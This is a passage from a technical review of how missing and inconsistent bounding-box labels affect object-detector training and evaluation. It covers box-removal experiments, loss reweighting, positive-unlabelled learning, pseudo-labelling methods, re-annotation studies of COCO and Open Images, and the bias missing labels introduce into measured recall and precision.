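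Lower confidence scores do little damage to AP, which depends only on the order of the detections. If patches of background score 0.1, dogs that score 0.7 still rank above them. But a user who keeps only detections above 0.8 would lose all of those dogs, so Wu and colleagues recommend choosing a separate confidence threshold for each class.

Their experiments fit this explanation. After they removed 30% of PASCAL VOC's boxes, Faster R-CNN lost little AP50, but the loss grew as they raised the confidence threshold. The detector also hadn't simply memorised which objects were unlabelled. Its AP50 on the training images, scored against the complete labels, was 84%, whereas a detector that treated every unlabelled object as background would have found at most about 70% of the objects.

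The result is different if the missing boxes depend on something visible, such as size. Suppose two thirds of the people in a dataset are large and one third are small, and annotators boxed 95% of the large ones but only 20% of the small ones. The overall omission rate is again 30%. A detector that can tell the two groups apart will tend to score large people near 0.95 and small ones near 0.20. A postbox that scores 0.30 because it looks a little like a person will then rank above the small people, and lowering the confidence threshold can't correct the order.

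*From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that two detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, rarely predicted small boxes for pedestrians in KITTI, although the corrected labels contained many. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of small objects in the training data.

### Experiments that remove boxes

Researchers measure the harm from missing boxes by deleting boxes from the training labels. In an early example, *Missing Labels in Object Detection* (Xu, Bai and Ghanem, 2019), removing 20% of the objects lowered the score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from about 70 to 65, according to *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024).

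Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, compared two detectors at several levels of removal. The table sets their results beside those of Wu and colleagues and the Delft thesis by Michielsen. All the figures are AP50 on VOC except Michielsen's, which are AP averaged over the stricter thresholds too:

| Study and detector | All boxes | About 20% removed | 30% removed | About 40% removed | 50% removed | 65% removed |
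|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 81.3 | – | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.1 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 77.8 | 75.1 | – | 71.7 | – | 59.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, RetinaNet | 76.8 | 71.6 | – | 67.4 | – | 59.8 |
| Michielsen, YOLOv8 | 54.1 | – | 51.9 | 52.2 | 46.2 | – |

The percentages of boxes removed understate how many objects had no box. Penquitt and colleagues found that the original VOC 2012 labels already missed 18.6% of visible objects, so removing 30% of the boxes leaves about 57% of the objects labelled. However, both Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues left at least one box in every image, whereas an annotator can overlook the only object in a photograph.

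Wu and colleagues also separated the two kinds of harm. In an extra experiment, they removed boxes but excluded the matching regions from training, so that the detector lost examples without learning that those objects were background:

| Boxes removed | Total loss of AP50 | Loss from having fewer examples | Further loss from treating objects as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
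| 40% | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

Roughly half of the damage therefore comes from training the detector to treat unlabelled objects as background. A method that only prevents this can't undo the other half.

These experiments removed boxes without regard to size. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label*, also tested a more realistic pattern. They trained a pedestrian detector on KAIST, a dataset of street scenes that pairs ordinary photographs with thermal images, and removed 30% of the boxes either at random or with a preference for small ones. Their score is the miss rate, the percentage of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to find, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms. Lower is better:

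| Training boxes | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.58 | 7.95 | 6.95 |
| 30% removed at random | 13.04 | 14.02 | 10.74 |
| 30% removed, mostly small | 13.89 | 15.50 | 10.88 |

Removing mostly small boxes did more harm than removing boxes at random, as expected from the argument about ranking, but the extra loss of 0.85 points is modest compared with the 5.46 points lost through random removal. The difference comes almost entirely from the daytime images, and Lee and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

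Michielsen's results suggest that missing boxes reduce accuracy more on datasets with many small objects. With half of the boxes removed, YOLOv8 lost about 29% of its AP on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs full of small people and vehicles, compared with 15% on VOC. He ran the VisDrone experiment only once, and the two datasets differ in much more than object size.

### A few complete images or many incomplete ones?

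A team with a limited budget for boxes can label a few images completely or many images partly. Yang and colleagues compared these options on VOC and COCO with equal numbers of boxes, and the detector trained on fewer, completely labelled images scored higher. Lee and colleagues similarly report a lower miss rate when only a random 10% of the images had labels (12.68) than when all images had labels but 30% of the boxes were missing (13.89).

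Aerial photographs give the opposite result. In *S2Teacher*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used DOTA, an aerial dataset that in one version has 143 objects per image, compared with about 7 in COCO. An ordinary detector scored an AP50 of 57.2 when trained on 7.9% of the boxes, spread over all the images. A method trained on about the same number of boxes, but with 10% of the images fully labelled and the rest unlabelled, scored 55.2, even though it also learned from the unlabelled images. Lin and colleagues argue that objects in one aerial photograph tend to look alike, so labelling yet another parked car there helps less than labelling a few cars from another place.

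Their way of choosing boxes may have contributed, because they kept at least one box for every class present in an image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SPWOOD* that this keeps a disproportionate share of boxes from rare classes. Since AP gives every class equal weight, those extra boxes can raise the overall score considerably.

### One-stage and two-stage detectors

A one-stage detector, such as RetinaNet or YOLO, classifies a dense grid of candidate regions in a single step. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first picks out a few hundred regions that look like objects of any kind, then classifies only those.

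According to Wu and colleagues, the first stage is less sensitive to missing labels because each training step uses only a small random sample of background regions, perhaps 128 out of hundreds of thousands. If 50 of 200,000 background regions cover an unlabelled dog, the sample contains on average 128 × 50 / 200,000 ≈ 0.03 of them, so the first stage rarely trains on that dog as background. A one-stage detector without such sampling trains on all 50 at every step, and focal loss gives them extra weight.

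The second stage has no such protection, because it receives the regions most likely to contain objects, including unlabelled ones. When Wu and colleagues removed 30% of the boxes for the first stage only, the detector's performance didn't change, which suggests that most of the damage happens in the second stage.

Zhang and colleagues' results partly support the distinction. With about 20% of the boxes removed, RetinaNet lost 5.2 points and Faster R-CNN lost 2.7, but with 65% removed, they lost 17.0 and 18.1 respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Faster R-CNN because the version tested used hard example mining.

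Other experiments don't show a clear advantage for two-stage detectors. In Lin and colleagues' tests without any remedy for missing boxes, the one-stage detector led by 1.4 points with the sparsest labels and trailed by 1.0 with the fullest, although they describe two-stage detectors as inherently better suited to incomplete labels. In Michielsen's experiments, YOLOv8 handled missing boxes better than Faster R-CNN, but it also had more training. How a team trains a detector can therefore matter as much as the number of stages.

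### Giving doubtful background less weight

The simplest remedy is to ignore every background region far from a labelled box, since unlabelled objects could be there. Regions that partly overlap a labelled box are safer examples of background, because they are usually badly placed versions of that box. But this remedy discards too many useful background examples. A bottle that resembles a pedestrian, for instance, is never used in training if no labelled object is nearby, so the detector can't learn to reject it. With 30% of VOC's boxes removed, Wu and colleagues found that ignoring these regions lowered AP50 from 76.8 to 74.7.

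Their alternative, soft sampling, keeps such regions but reduces their influence. Each background region gets a weight that depends on its IoU with the nearest labelled box, written o:

weight = 0.25 + 0.75 × exp(−50 × exp(−20 × o))

A region with no overlap gets a weight of 0.25, while regions with IoUs of 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.55 and 0.91. This weighting raised AP50 to 78.2, compared with 79.3 when the researchers excluded exactly the right regions. On 50 classes from Open Images, whose labels are already incomplete, the weighting raised the score from 42.6 to 45.9.

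Zhang and colleagues' background recalibration loss also uses the detector's own predictions. It applies to regions whose IoU with every labelled box is below 0.1. If the detector gives such a region a probability above 0.5 of being an object, the program calculates the loss as if the region had a label. For the unlabelled dog, this reduces the focal loss from 1.87 to 0.001. The program also multiplies the loss for every region below the IoU threshold by 0.1.

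With 65% of VOC's boxes removed, the method raised RetinaNet's AP50 from 59.8 to 66.2. With half of COCO's boxes removed, it raised AP from 23.7 to 32.7. Most of the gain on VOC came from the lower weight, since reversing the loss at full weight added only about one point. On VOC's complete labels, the method lowered the score from 76.8 to 75.3. If the detector mistakes a bush for a person, the reversed loss reinforces the mistake.

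### Positive-unlabelled learning

Yang and colleagues avoid judging individual regions. They treat labelled objects as positive examples and everything else as an unlabelled mixture of objects and background. Let π be the share of objects in that mixture. The average loss from treating the whole mixture as background then has two parts:

loss on mixture = π × loss on objects + (1 − π) × loss on real background

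Only the last term belongs in training. The program can't calculate it directly, but it can estimate the loss on objects from the labelled ones and subtract it. The total loss, which statisticians call the risk, becomes

R = π × L(labelled as objects) + max(0, L(unlabelled as background) − π × L(labelled as background))

If 20% of the unlabelled regions contain objects, and the detector gives every object a probability of 0.9 and every real background region 0.1, then treating all the unlabelled regions as background gives an average loss of 0.2 × 2.30 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.55. From the labelled objects, we can estimate that objects contribute 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46 of this, which leaves 0.09 for the real background. When a neural network fits its training labels too closely, this difference can fall below zero, so the "max" keeps it at zero or above.

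The method needs a value for π, which changes during training as the detector's first stage gets better at proposing objects. Yang and colleagues estimate it from the share of proposals to which the first stage assigns more than a 50% probability of being objects, and smooth the estimate over successive images.

They applied the formula only to the first stage of Faster R-CNN. It improved AP50 on VOC and COCO at a wide range of removal levels, though training on fewer images with complete labels still worked better. On Visual Genome, a crowdsourced dataset with so many classes that annotators left out many objects, AP50 rose from 17.4 to 19.9. The formula also raised the share of objects that the first stage found when half of VOC's boxes were missing, so random sampling doesn't completely protect that stage from missing boxes.

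The subtraction relies on labelled objects being representative of unlabelled ones. If annotators boxed mostly large people, the loss on large people is a poor estimate of the loss on small ones, and the formula corrects by the wrong amount.

### Filling the gaps with pseudo-labels

Lower weights and positive-unlabelled learning reduce the damage from wrong background labels, but they don't replace the lost examples. Newer methods also try to recover those examples by finding the unlabelled objects and training on them, a shift that *MonoSAOD* (2026) describes.

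The basic method for handling missing boxes is to train a detector on the incomplete labels, add its confident predictions as pseudo-labels, and train again. But the first detector has learned to treat unlabelled objects as background, so its predictions miss objects too. *Co-mining* (2020) instead runs two branches of a network on different versions of an image, and each branch supplies pseudo-labels for the other.

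Choosing which of the teacher's predictions to accept is also difficult. If 30% of the boxes are missing at random, even correct detections tend towards a score of 0.7, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 would reject most of them. Calibrated Teacher, a 2023 method, rescales the scores to match how often the teacher's predictions are correct.

Lee and colleagues' method, SAMPD, uses a teacher and a student detector. It compares the internal features of each pseudo-labelled region with those of labelled pedestrians. Close matches count as pedestrians, poor matches as background, and the program leaves uncertain ones out of this comparison. It also pastes labelled pedestrians into other images with similar brightness and gradually promotes the best pseudo-labels to the status of human labels. The table gives miss rates on KAIST after the removal of mostly small boxes:

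| Method | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 13.89 | 19.27 | 31.87 |
| Basic pseudo-labels | 11.95 | 18.09 | 29.43 |
| Background recalibration loss | 11.90 | 17.93 | 28.71 |
| Co-mining | 11.66 | 17.90 | 28.80 |
| Calibrated Teacher | 10.47 | 17.67 | 25.48 |
| SAMPD | 8.56 | 15.27 | 23.52 |

With 30% of the labels removed, SAMPD came close to the miss rate of 7.58 that the ordinary detector reached with complete labels. SAMPD also lowered the miss rate with complete labels, to 6.50, so recovering missing labels doesn't explain all of its gain. Calibrated Teacher raised the miss rate with complete labels to 9.87, so a remedy for missing labels can make a detector worse when few are missing.

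S2Teacher, Lin and colleagues' method for aerial images, adds pseudo-labels gradually:

1. Take the teacher's 30 most confident predictions that don't already match a human label.
2. Group predictions that overlap, and average each group into one box. A group with more members gets a higher score.
3. Discard a box if the variety of pixel values inside it is unusual for its class.
4. Raise a box's score if the teacher finds it again on the next pass through the images, and lower the score if it doesn't.
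5. Once the score exceeds 1, treat the box as a human label, so that the teacher can move on to harder objects.

With 14% of DOTA's boxes, the method raised AP50 from 63.3 to 69.1, compared with 70.8 for complete labels. Lower weights for doubtful background added only 0.5 points, the grouped pseudo-labels added another 4.3, and the filtering and repeated checks added 1.1. On a later version of DOTA, two standard methods that generate all their pseudo-labels at once gained only 0.2 points at the same setting.

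SPWOOD, the 2026 method, handles even sparser labels. It gives doubtful background less weight and adds pseudo-labels to images that have no human labels. When only 10% of DOTA's images were labeled, and those images had only about 10% of their boxes, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report an AP50 of 48.5 for SPWOOD, against 36.8 for S2Teacher and 43.4 for another recent method. With 30% of the images and 20% of their boxes, SPWOOD scored 60.3, S2Teacher 55.5 and the other method 56.6.

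### When pseudo-labels repeat the omissions

A teacher can add a missing box only if it has learned to recognise that kind of object from other examples. In the earlier example with a 30% omission rate, people score about 0.7 when boxes are missing at random, so a threshold of 0.6 would recover most of the missing boxes. If the missing boxes are mainly those of small people, those people score about 0.20 and get no pseudo-labels. The student then trains on them as background, just as the teacher did. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would recover them, but it would also give a pseudo-label to the postbox, which scores 0.30.

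Methods that accept only typical-looking objects can add to this problem. S2Teacher's pixel test keeps boxes within one standard deviation of the average for their class. If the values follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, the test also rejects about a third of the correct boxes, the least typical ones.

SAMPD's results show that pseudo-labels can still work when small objects are more likely to be missing boxes. But Lee and colleagues removed boxes from nearly complete labels and left at least one in each image that had any. Small pedestrians who appeared alone therefore kept their boxes, and the teacher could learn from them. If annotators had ignored every pedestrian below a certain size, the teacher would have had no labeled examples that small.

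An unlabelled region can also contain an object that isn't on the class list. Han, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection*, point out that most pseudo-label methods assume every object belongs to a listed class. A dog detector may therefore add "dog" labels to unlisted foxes. The paper's method compares the detector's class predictions for the same region in two altered versions of an image. If the region looks like an object but the predictions disagree, the method treats it as a candidate for a separate "unknown" class.

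A teacher model trained on a different, more complete dataset could recognise objects that the target dataset's annotators always skip. Zhang and colleagues note that this is often impractical because datasets have different class lists. For example, a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes can't supply boxes for most of the 600 classes in Open Images.

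## Whether retraining on corrected labels gives better detectors

Retraining a detector on corrected labels usually raises its score on corrected test labels and lowers its score on the original ones. Detectors clearly learn the conventions of the people who labelled their training images. It is harder to tell whether retraining also makes them better at finding objects, and the best evidence that it does is a gain of about one point of AP.

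A few research teams have tested the effect of real labeling errors, rather than deliberately added ones, by replacing a dataset's labels with more careful ones, training the same model on each version and comparing the results.

### Professional re-annotation of ten classes

The most detailed comparison is *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, 2022). For this study, professional annotators relabeled five classes in about 80,000 COCO images and five classes in 5,000 Open Images photographs. They followed detailed rules for each class, and inspectors checked 30% to 60% of their work. The number of boxes rose by 44% in COCO and 47% in Open Images, because the new annotators drew a separate box around each object in a crowd and found objects missing from the original labels.

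The researchers trained five detectors on the old labels and again on the new ones, then tested each version on both sets. The table gives AP, leaving out DETR on COCO because its AP there was below 10.

| Dataset and detector | Old training, old test | New training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 35.2 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
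| COCO, SSD | 16.0 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| COCO, YOLOv3 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| COCO, EfficientDet | 14.0 | 13.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Open Images, Faster R-CNN | 38.7 | 34.9 | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| Open Images, SSD | 36.6 | 33.2 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| Open Images, YOLOv3 | 34.4 | 31.2 | 39.0 | 41.7 |
| Open Images, EfficientDet | 41.3 | 38.1 | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| Open Images, DETR | 37.9 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 42.9 |

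Ma and colleagues conclude that the new labels lowered AP on COCO and raised it on Open Images. They compare detectors trained and tested on the original labels with detectors trained and tested on the new ones, so the difference mixes the effect of retraining with the effect of changing the test. Faster R-CNN gained 7.8 points on Open Images, but half of that gain came from changing the test labels alone.

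When both the original and the retrained detectors were scored on the old test labels, the retrained ones did worse in all nine comparisons. On the new test labels, they did better in all five comparisons on Open Images but in only one of four on COCO.

The effect also varied by class. These are the changes in Faster R-CNN's AP when only the training labels changed:

| Class | Change on old test labels | Change on new test labels |
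|---|---|---|
| COCO, car | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| COCO, chair | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| COCO, cup | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| COCO, person | −0.1 | +4.8 |
| COCO, traffic light | −1.2 | +2.7 |
| Open Images, building | −9.2 | +6.3 |
| Open Images, car | −3.5 | +6.1 |
| Open Images, dog | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Open Images, flower | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Open Images, person | −4.5 | +6.1 |

The results for people in COCO are the most encouraging. Detectors trained on the new labels scored almost as well on the old test as those trained on the old labels, and much better on the new test. For dogs, the choice of training labels hardly mattered. Chairs had the worst results on COCO, probably because the definition changed. For example, some objects that COCO's workers had labeled as chairs count as benches under the new rules.

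The rules also explain why AP for people moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. When both training and test labels changed, Faster R-CNN's AP for people fell from 51.6 to 42.4 on COCO but rose from 17.6 to 45.9 on Open Images. The COCO rules made the task harder because they covered as many people as possible, including body parts, reflections and people on posters. Ma and colleagues made the task easier on Open Images by leaving reflections, posters and small body parts out of the rules and recommending a limit of about 15 boxes per class in each image.

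The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers dropped images in which the annotators found nothing that met the new rules, including almost 10% of the Open Images photographs, so the old and new test sets don't contain exactly the same images. The Open Images test set had only about 500 images, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Ma and colleagues also looked at examples of the detections. They found those of the retrained detectors generally more acceptable, even on COCO.

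### Why a detector does best on labels like its own

A labeling convention can affect scores without any difference in skill. Suppose the test images show 80 real people and 20 people on posters. A detector trained on labels that count people on posters finds all 100, while one trained on labels that leave them out finds only the 80 real people. Neither makes any other mistake.

| | AP if test labels include posters | AP if test labels leave posters out |
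|---|---|---|
| Trained with posters | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Trained without posters | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When the test labels omit posters, the first detector has 20 false positives. If these are spread evenly through its ranking, precision and AP both stay near 0.8. When the test labels include posters, the second detector's recall stops at 0.8, so the last fifth of the precision-recall curve adds nothing to its AP.

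The results for Sama-COCO, a labelling company's re-annotation of COCO, are similar. Zimmermann and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and on Sama-COCO with identical settings. Compared with the version trained on COCO, the version trained on Sama-COCO scored 1.9 points lower on COCO's test labels (38.4 against 40.3) and 1.8 points higher on Sama-COCO's (40.9 against 39.1).

On Sama-COCO's test labels, retraining helped most with small objects, raising their AP from 22.9 to 25.7, compared with a rise from 53.5 to 54.5 for large objects. Sama-COCO's extra small objects may have helped. But the retrained detector did worse on small objects when the researchers tested it on COCO's labels, which suggests that it had also learned different rules about which small objects to box.

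Zimmermann and colleagues also scored each set of human labels as if it were a detector's output. COCO's labels scored 47.0 AP against Sama-COCO's, and Sama-COCO's scored 48.3 against COCO's. A detector that copied one set perfectly would therefore score badly on the other. The researchers advise caution about merging datasets with conflicting labeling styles, because extra images can lower a detector's score if their labels follow different rules.

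### A smaller model with better labels

The largest gain on COCO comes from COCO-ReM, the version with redrawn outlines and added objects. Singh and colleagues trained two detectors from the ViTDet family, which uses transformers to process the image. They could afford to train only the base size, so they compared it with published base and large models that had trained on the original labels. All of the scores are on COCO-ReM's test labels:

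| Detector | Base model, original labels | Large model, original labels | Base model, COCO-ReM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN ViTDet | 50.5 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Cascade ViTDet | 51.4 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The better labels raised AP by nearly 5 points, slightly more than switching to a model about three times larger did. The retrained models also reached high scores earlier in training.

However, these figures are mask AP, which compares the detector's outlines, rather than its boxes, with the reference labels. COCO-ReM changed both the outlines and the number of labelled objects, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from filling in missing labels.

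Singh and colleagues used the Segment Anything Model to redraw the outlines in both the training and test images, so a retrained detector could also score higher by learning that model's way of drawing edges. Training on Sama-COCO's labels raised mask AP by 2.4 points on its own test labels but lowered it by 2.3 on COCO's, which shows that drawing style can matter. Singh and colleagues don't report how their retrained models score on the original labels, which would have helped check for this effect.

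### What detectors copy from the original labels

Testing on COCO-ReM also shows patterns that detectors have learned from COCO. Singh and colleagues tested four strong detectors trained on the original labels. The detectors scored higher on COCO-ReM's labels than on COCO's in 69 of the 80 classes. The other 11 were bowl, dining table, scissors, bed, banana, couch, train, skis, donut, refrigerator and apple.

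The researchers trace the lower scores to three habits in the original labels:

- **Holes:** COCO's drawing tool couldn't cut a hole out of an outline, so the outlines of scissors fill in the finger holes.
- **Occlusion:** Some outlines run straight across objects in front, such as the plates on a dining table or a person on a bed.
- **Groups:** Some outlines cover a whole bunch of bananas or several apples.

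Singh and colleagues looked at the predictions and found that the detectors often filled in the holes of scissors and included the objects on dining tables as part of the table. For the grouped classes, the evidence is the lower score.

Some of these habits affect boxes more than others. A hole inside an object has no effect on its box, and an object in front changes the box only if it covers an outer edge. Grouping replaces several boxes with one, so a detector that has learned to put one box around five bananas can match at most one of five separate labels, and usually matches none.

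Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar difference for people wearing ties. COCO's outline of a person runs across the tie, while Sama-COCO's goes around it, and detectors trained on each dataset outline such objects the way its labels do.

### Three explanations for a higher score

If retraining on corrected labels raises a detector's score, there are three possible reasons:

- **Less noise:** The boxes have more accurate edges and fewer wrong classes, so the detector learns from better examples.
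- **More labelled objects:** The detector has more examples to learn from and treats fewer real objects as background.
- **A closer match to the test convention:** The detector learns to box the same things, in the same way, as the people who labelled the test images.

Training labels with less noise and more labelled objects should improve a detector for almost any purpose. Training labels that more closely match a particular labelling convention help only users who want objects boxed that way.

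Scoring the detector on both the old and new test labels can help show whether retraining improved it or only changed the labeling convention it follows. A better detector should score higher on both sets, while a change in convention alone should raise the score on the new labels and lower it on the old ones.

Penquitt and colleagues ran this comparison in 2026 for three of the datasets they had re-annotated, using Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv8. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones. It gives the change in box AP from retraining, as a range where there were several detectors:

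| Corrected labels | Detectors | Change on old test labels | Change on new test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, COCO | 4 | −2.0 to −0.2 | −0.6 to +1.8 |
| Ma and colleagues, Open Images | 5 | −4.4 to −3.2 | +1.3 to +3.9 |
| Sama-COCO | 1 | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| Penquitt and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 3 | −2.7 to +0.1 | +0.3 to +1.8 |
| Penquitt and colleagues, Cityscapes | 3 | −0.5 to +0.7 | +0.4 to +1.5 |
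| Penquitt and colleagues, KITTI | 3 | −44.0 to −36.3 | +27.5 to +34.1 |

Retraining on corrected labels lowered the detector's score on the old test labels in 17 of the 19 comparisons and raised it on the new test labels in 16. Differences in labeling conventions therefore explain much of the change in scores, though they may also obscure some real improvement.

KITTI is the extreme case. A detector trained to box the objects in KITTI's "don't care" regions gets many false positives when scored on the old labels, but these probably explain only part of the loss. The old labels have three eighths fewer boxes than the new ones. If the same share of the retrained detector's boxes were false positives, spread evenly through its ranking, AP would fall by about that fraction, or 24 to 29 points. The rest of the loss may come from the two groups of annotators placing box edges differently.

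Cityscapes comes closest to isolating the effect of missing labels, because the only change to its training labels was the addition of boxes. After retraining, Faster R-CNN improved by 1.5 points on the new test labels and by 0.7 on the old ones. A gain on the old labels is good evidence of a better detector, because a model trained on the old convention has an advantage on those labels. But RT-DETR and YOLOv8 got slightly worse on the old labels, and differences this small could be due to chance.

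### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Some recent studies correct the training and test labels together, so they can't show whether higher scores come from a better detector or an easier test. *SULAND v2* (2026), for example, presents a corrected dataset for finding landmines from drones and ground robots. YOLOv8 scored higher on the corrected version at all five model sizes, but each model was tested on the version it was trained on.

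*Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) describes a better-designed experiment on detecting weeds and crops. It corrects the training labels, retrains the same small YOLOv8 model with the same settings, and tests it on a fixed validation set, so an easier test can't explain any improvement. The design can still underestimate an improvement, because if the retrained detector learns to find plants that the validation labels leave out, those detections count as false positives.

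A fuller experiment would train the same model on four versions of the labels:

1. The original labels.
2. The original labels with corrected edges and classes, but no new objects.
3. The original labels with boxes added for missing objects, but no other changes.
4. Labels with both kinds of correction.

Comparing the second and third versions with the first would show the effects of less noise and of more labelled objects, respectively. Each version would need several training runs, since many of the differences in the table above are smaller than two points.

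The test labels would have to favour neither the old convention nor the new one. Penquitt and colleagues suggest using a third set of labels or a different task. Another option is to score only the objects whose boxes match in the old and new test labels, and to ignore detections of the rest. This would largely remove the advantage of matching a convention, but also leave out many of the small and crowded objects that the corrections were meant to add.

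The closest existing test is in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, where Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025) retrained five detectors on COCO labels that software had corrected. The detectors lost 0.5 to 2.0 points on COCO's own test labels but gained 0.6 to 1.4 on those of Objects365, a separate dataset. The gain suggests a real improvement, although the correction software had also used data from Objects365, and results on PASCAL VOC were mixed. The labeling conventions of Objects365 may also happen to be closer to the corrected COCO labels than to the original ones.

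## Why missing test labels raise measured recall and lower measured precision

Missing labels in a test set usually make a detector's precision look too low and its recall too high. A correct detection of an unlabelled object counts as a false positive, which lowers measured precision. Measured recall rises because annotators and detectors tend to miss the same small, dark or half-hidden objects, and an object that both miss isn't counted as a false negative.

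### How shared misses raise recall

Let a be the chance that annotators box a particular object, and d the chance that the detector finds it. Both are close to 1 for a cat on a sofa and close to 0 for a person far down a dark street. For any one object, assume that the two events are independent, so the chance that it gets both a label and a detection is a × d. Averaged over all the real objects in a large test set, this gives

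true recall = mean(d)

measured recall = labelled objects found / labelled objects = mean(a × d) / mean(a)

The difference between the two depends on the covariance of a and d, which is positive when objects with a high a also tend to have a high d:

Cov(a, d) = mean(a × d) − mean(a) × mean(d)

Substituting this into the formula for measured recall gives

measured recall = mean(d) + Cov(a, d) / mean(a)

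The last term is the bias. If annotators and the detector miss the same objects, it is positive and measured recall is too high. If their misses are unrelated, it is zero, and measured recall is correct no matter how many labels are missing. If the detector does best on the objects annotators skip, measured recall is too low. That could happen if annotators tire of boxing long rows of similar books that a detector finds easily.

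The independence assumption is reasonable when the annotators and the detector work separately. Shared habits don't violate it, because a and d already include them. It fails when annotators start from a detector's proposed boxes, as volunteers did in the Bengaluru traffic project. An object is then more likely to be labeled because that detector found it, which further raises the detector's measured recall.

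The covariance is probably usually positive, because the objects annotators miss are mostly small, partly hidden or crowded, and detectors have trouble with small objects too. On a measure similar to AP, Penquitt and colleagues found that the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO scored 38.4 on COCO's small objects and 78.8 on its large ones. When they switched to their more complete COCO labels, average recall fell for all six detectors they tested.

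The same problem arises in other kinds of positive-unlabelled data. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls the chance *a* the "propensity score". Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) argue in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most such data is biased, for example because the labelled examples are the more obvious ones.

### An example with 100 objects

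Suppose the test images contain 70 easy objects and 30 hard ones. Annotators box an easy object with a chance of 0.95 and a hard one with a chance of 0.4. The detector finds easy objects with a chance of 0.9 and hard ones with a chance of 0.3. It also returns 10 boxes that contain no object. On average, the objects divide up like this:

| | Detector finds it | Detector misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
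| Has a label | 63.45 | 15.05 | 78.5 |
| Has no label | 8.55 | 12.95 | 21.5 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

True recall is 72%, but measured recall is 63.45 / 78.5, or 80.8%. The detector misses 28 objects, but the annotators also missed about 13 of those, so the scoring code counts only about 15 misses.

The formula gives the same result. The mean of a is 0.785 and the covariance is 0.6345 − 0.785 × 0.72 = 0.0693, so the bias is 0.0693 / 0.785, or 8.8 percentage points.

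The detector returns 82 boxes, of which 72 contain a real object, so its true precision is 87.8%. Only 63.45 of the 82 boxes match a label, so its measured precision is 77.4%.

Other detectors with the same true scores can get very different measured ones:

| Chance of finding easy and hard objects | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 72% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 77.4% |
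| 0.72 and 0.72 | 72% | 72.0% | 87.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.60 and 1.00 | 72% | 66.1% | 87.8% | 63.3% |

The bias can reverse the ranking of two detectors. A detector that finds 80% of the easy objects and 60% of the hard ones, with the same 10 false alarms, has a true recall of 74% and a true precision of 88.1%, both slightly higher than those of the first detector in the table. But its measured recall is 76.9% and its measured precision is 71.9%, both lower than the first detector's measured scores.

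### Why precision is hard to correct

The effect on precision follows a similar formula:

measured precision = true precision × mean(a × d) / mean(d)

The fraction is the share of detected objects that have a label. It can't exceed 1, so missing labels never raise measured precision, except when an occasional detection happens to match a neighbouring object's label. In the example it is 63.45 / 72, or 88.1%. Measured precision falls less when the detector and the annotators miss the same objects, because a detector that finds mostly easy objects finds mostly labelled ones.

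An estimate of how many labels are missing may make it possible to correct measured precision. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows that precision-recall curves from partly labelled data are biased, but can be corrected if the share of positives among the unlabelled examples is known. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) estimates such curves by assuming that the known positives are a random sample of all positives.

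If the labels in the example were a random sample of the objects, the detector would find unlabelled objects as often as labelled ones. It would then find 80.8% of the 21.5 unlabelled objects, or about 17, and its precision would be 98.6%. It actually finds fewer than 9 of them, and its true precision is 87.8%. Correcting the measured precision under this assumption would therefore replace an underestimate of 10 points with an overestimate of 11.

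Nor does the annotators' miss rate alone allow anyone to correct recall. It gives only a range, because the detector may have found none of the unlabelled objects or all of them:

mean(a) × measured recall ≤ true recall ≤ mean(a) × measured recall + 1 − mean(a)

If a detector's measured recall on COCO is 80% and the annotators missed 13% of the objects, its true recall is between 70% and 83%. If they missed a third of the objects, it is between 53% and 87%.

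AP can be nearly correct even when measured precision and recall are both wrong. If right and wrong detections are spread evenly through the ranking, AP is roughly precision times recall. In the example, that product is 0.632 for the true values and 0.625 for the measured ones. The products are close because measured precision is too low and measured recall is too high.

### Why evaluators turn to recall

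Precision is especially misleading when a detector is supposed to find objects of any kind. *Opening up Open World Tracking* (Liu, Zulfikar and colleagues, 2021) explains that labelling every object in a video costs too much, and that nobody has a consistent definition of "object" for deciding which unlabelled regions are empty. People can still agree that particular things are objects, so researchers can label those and measure how many a system finds.

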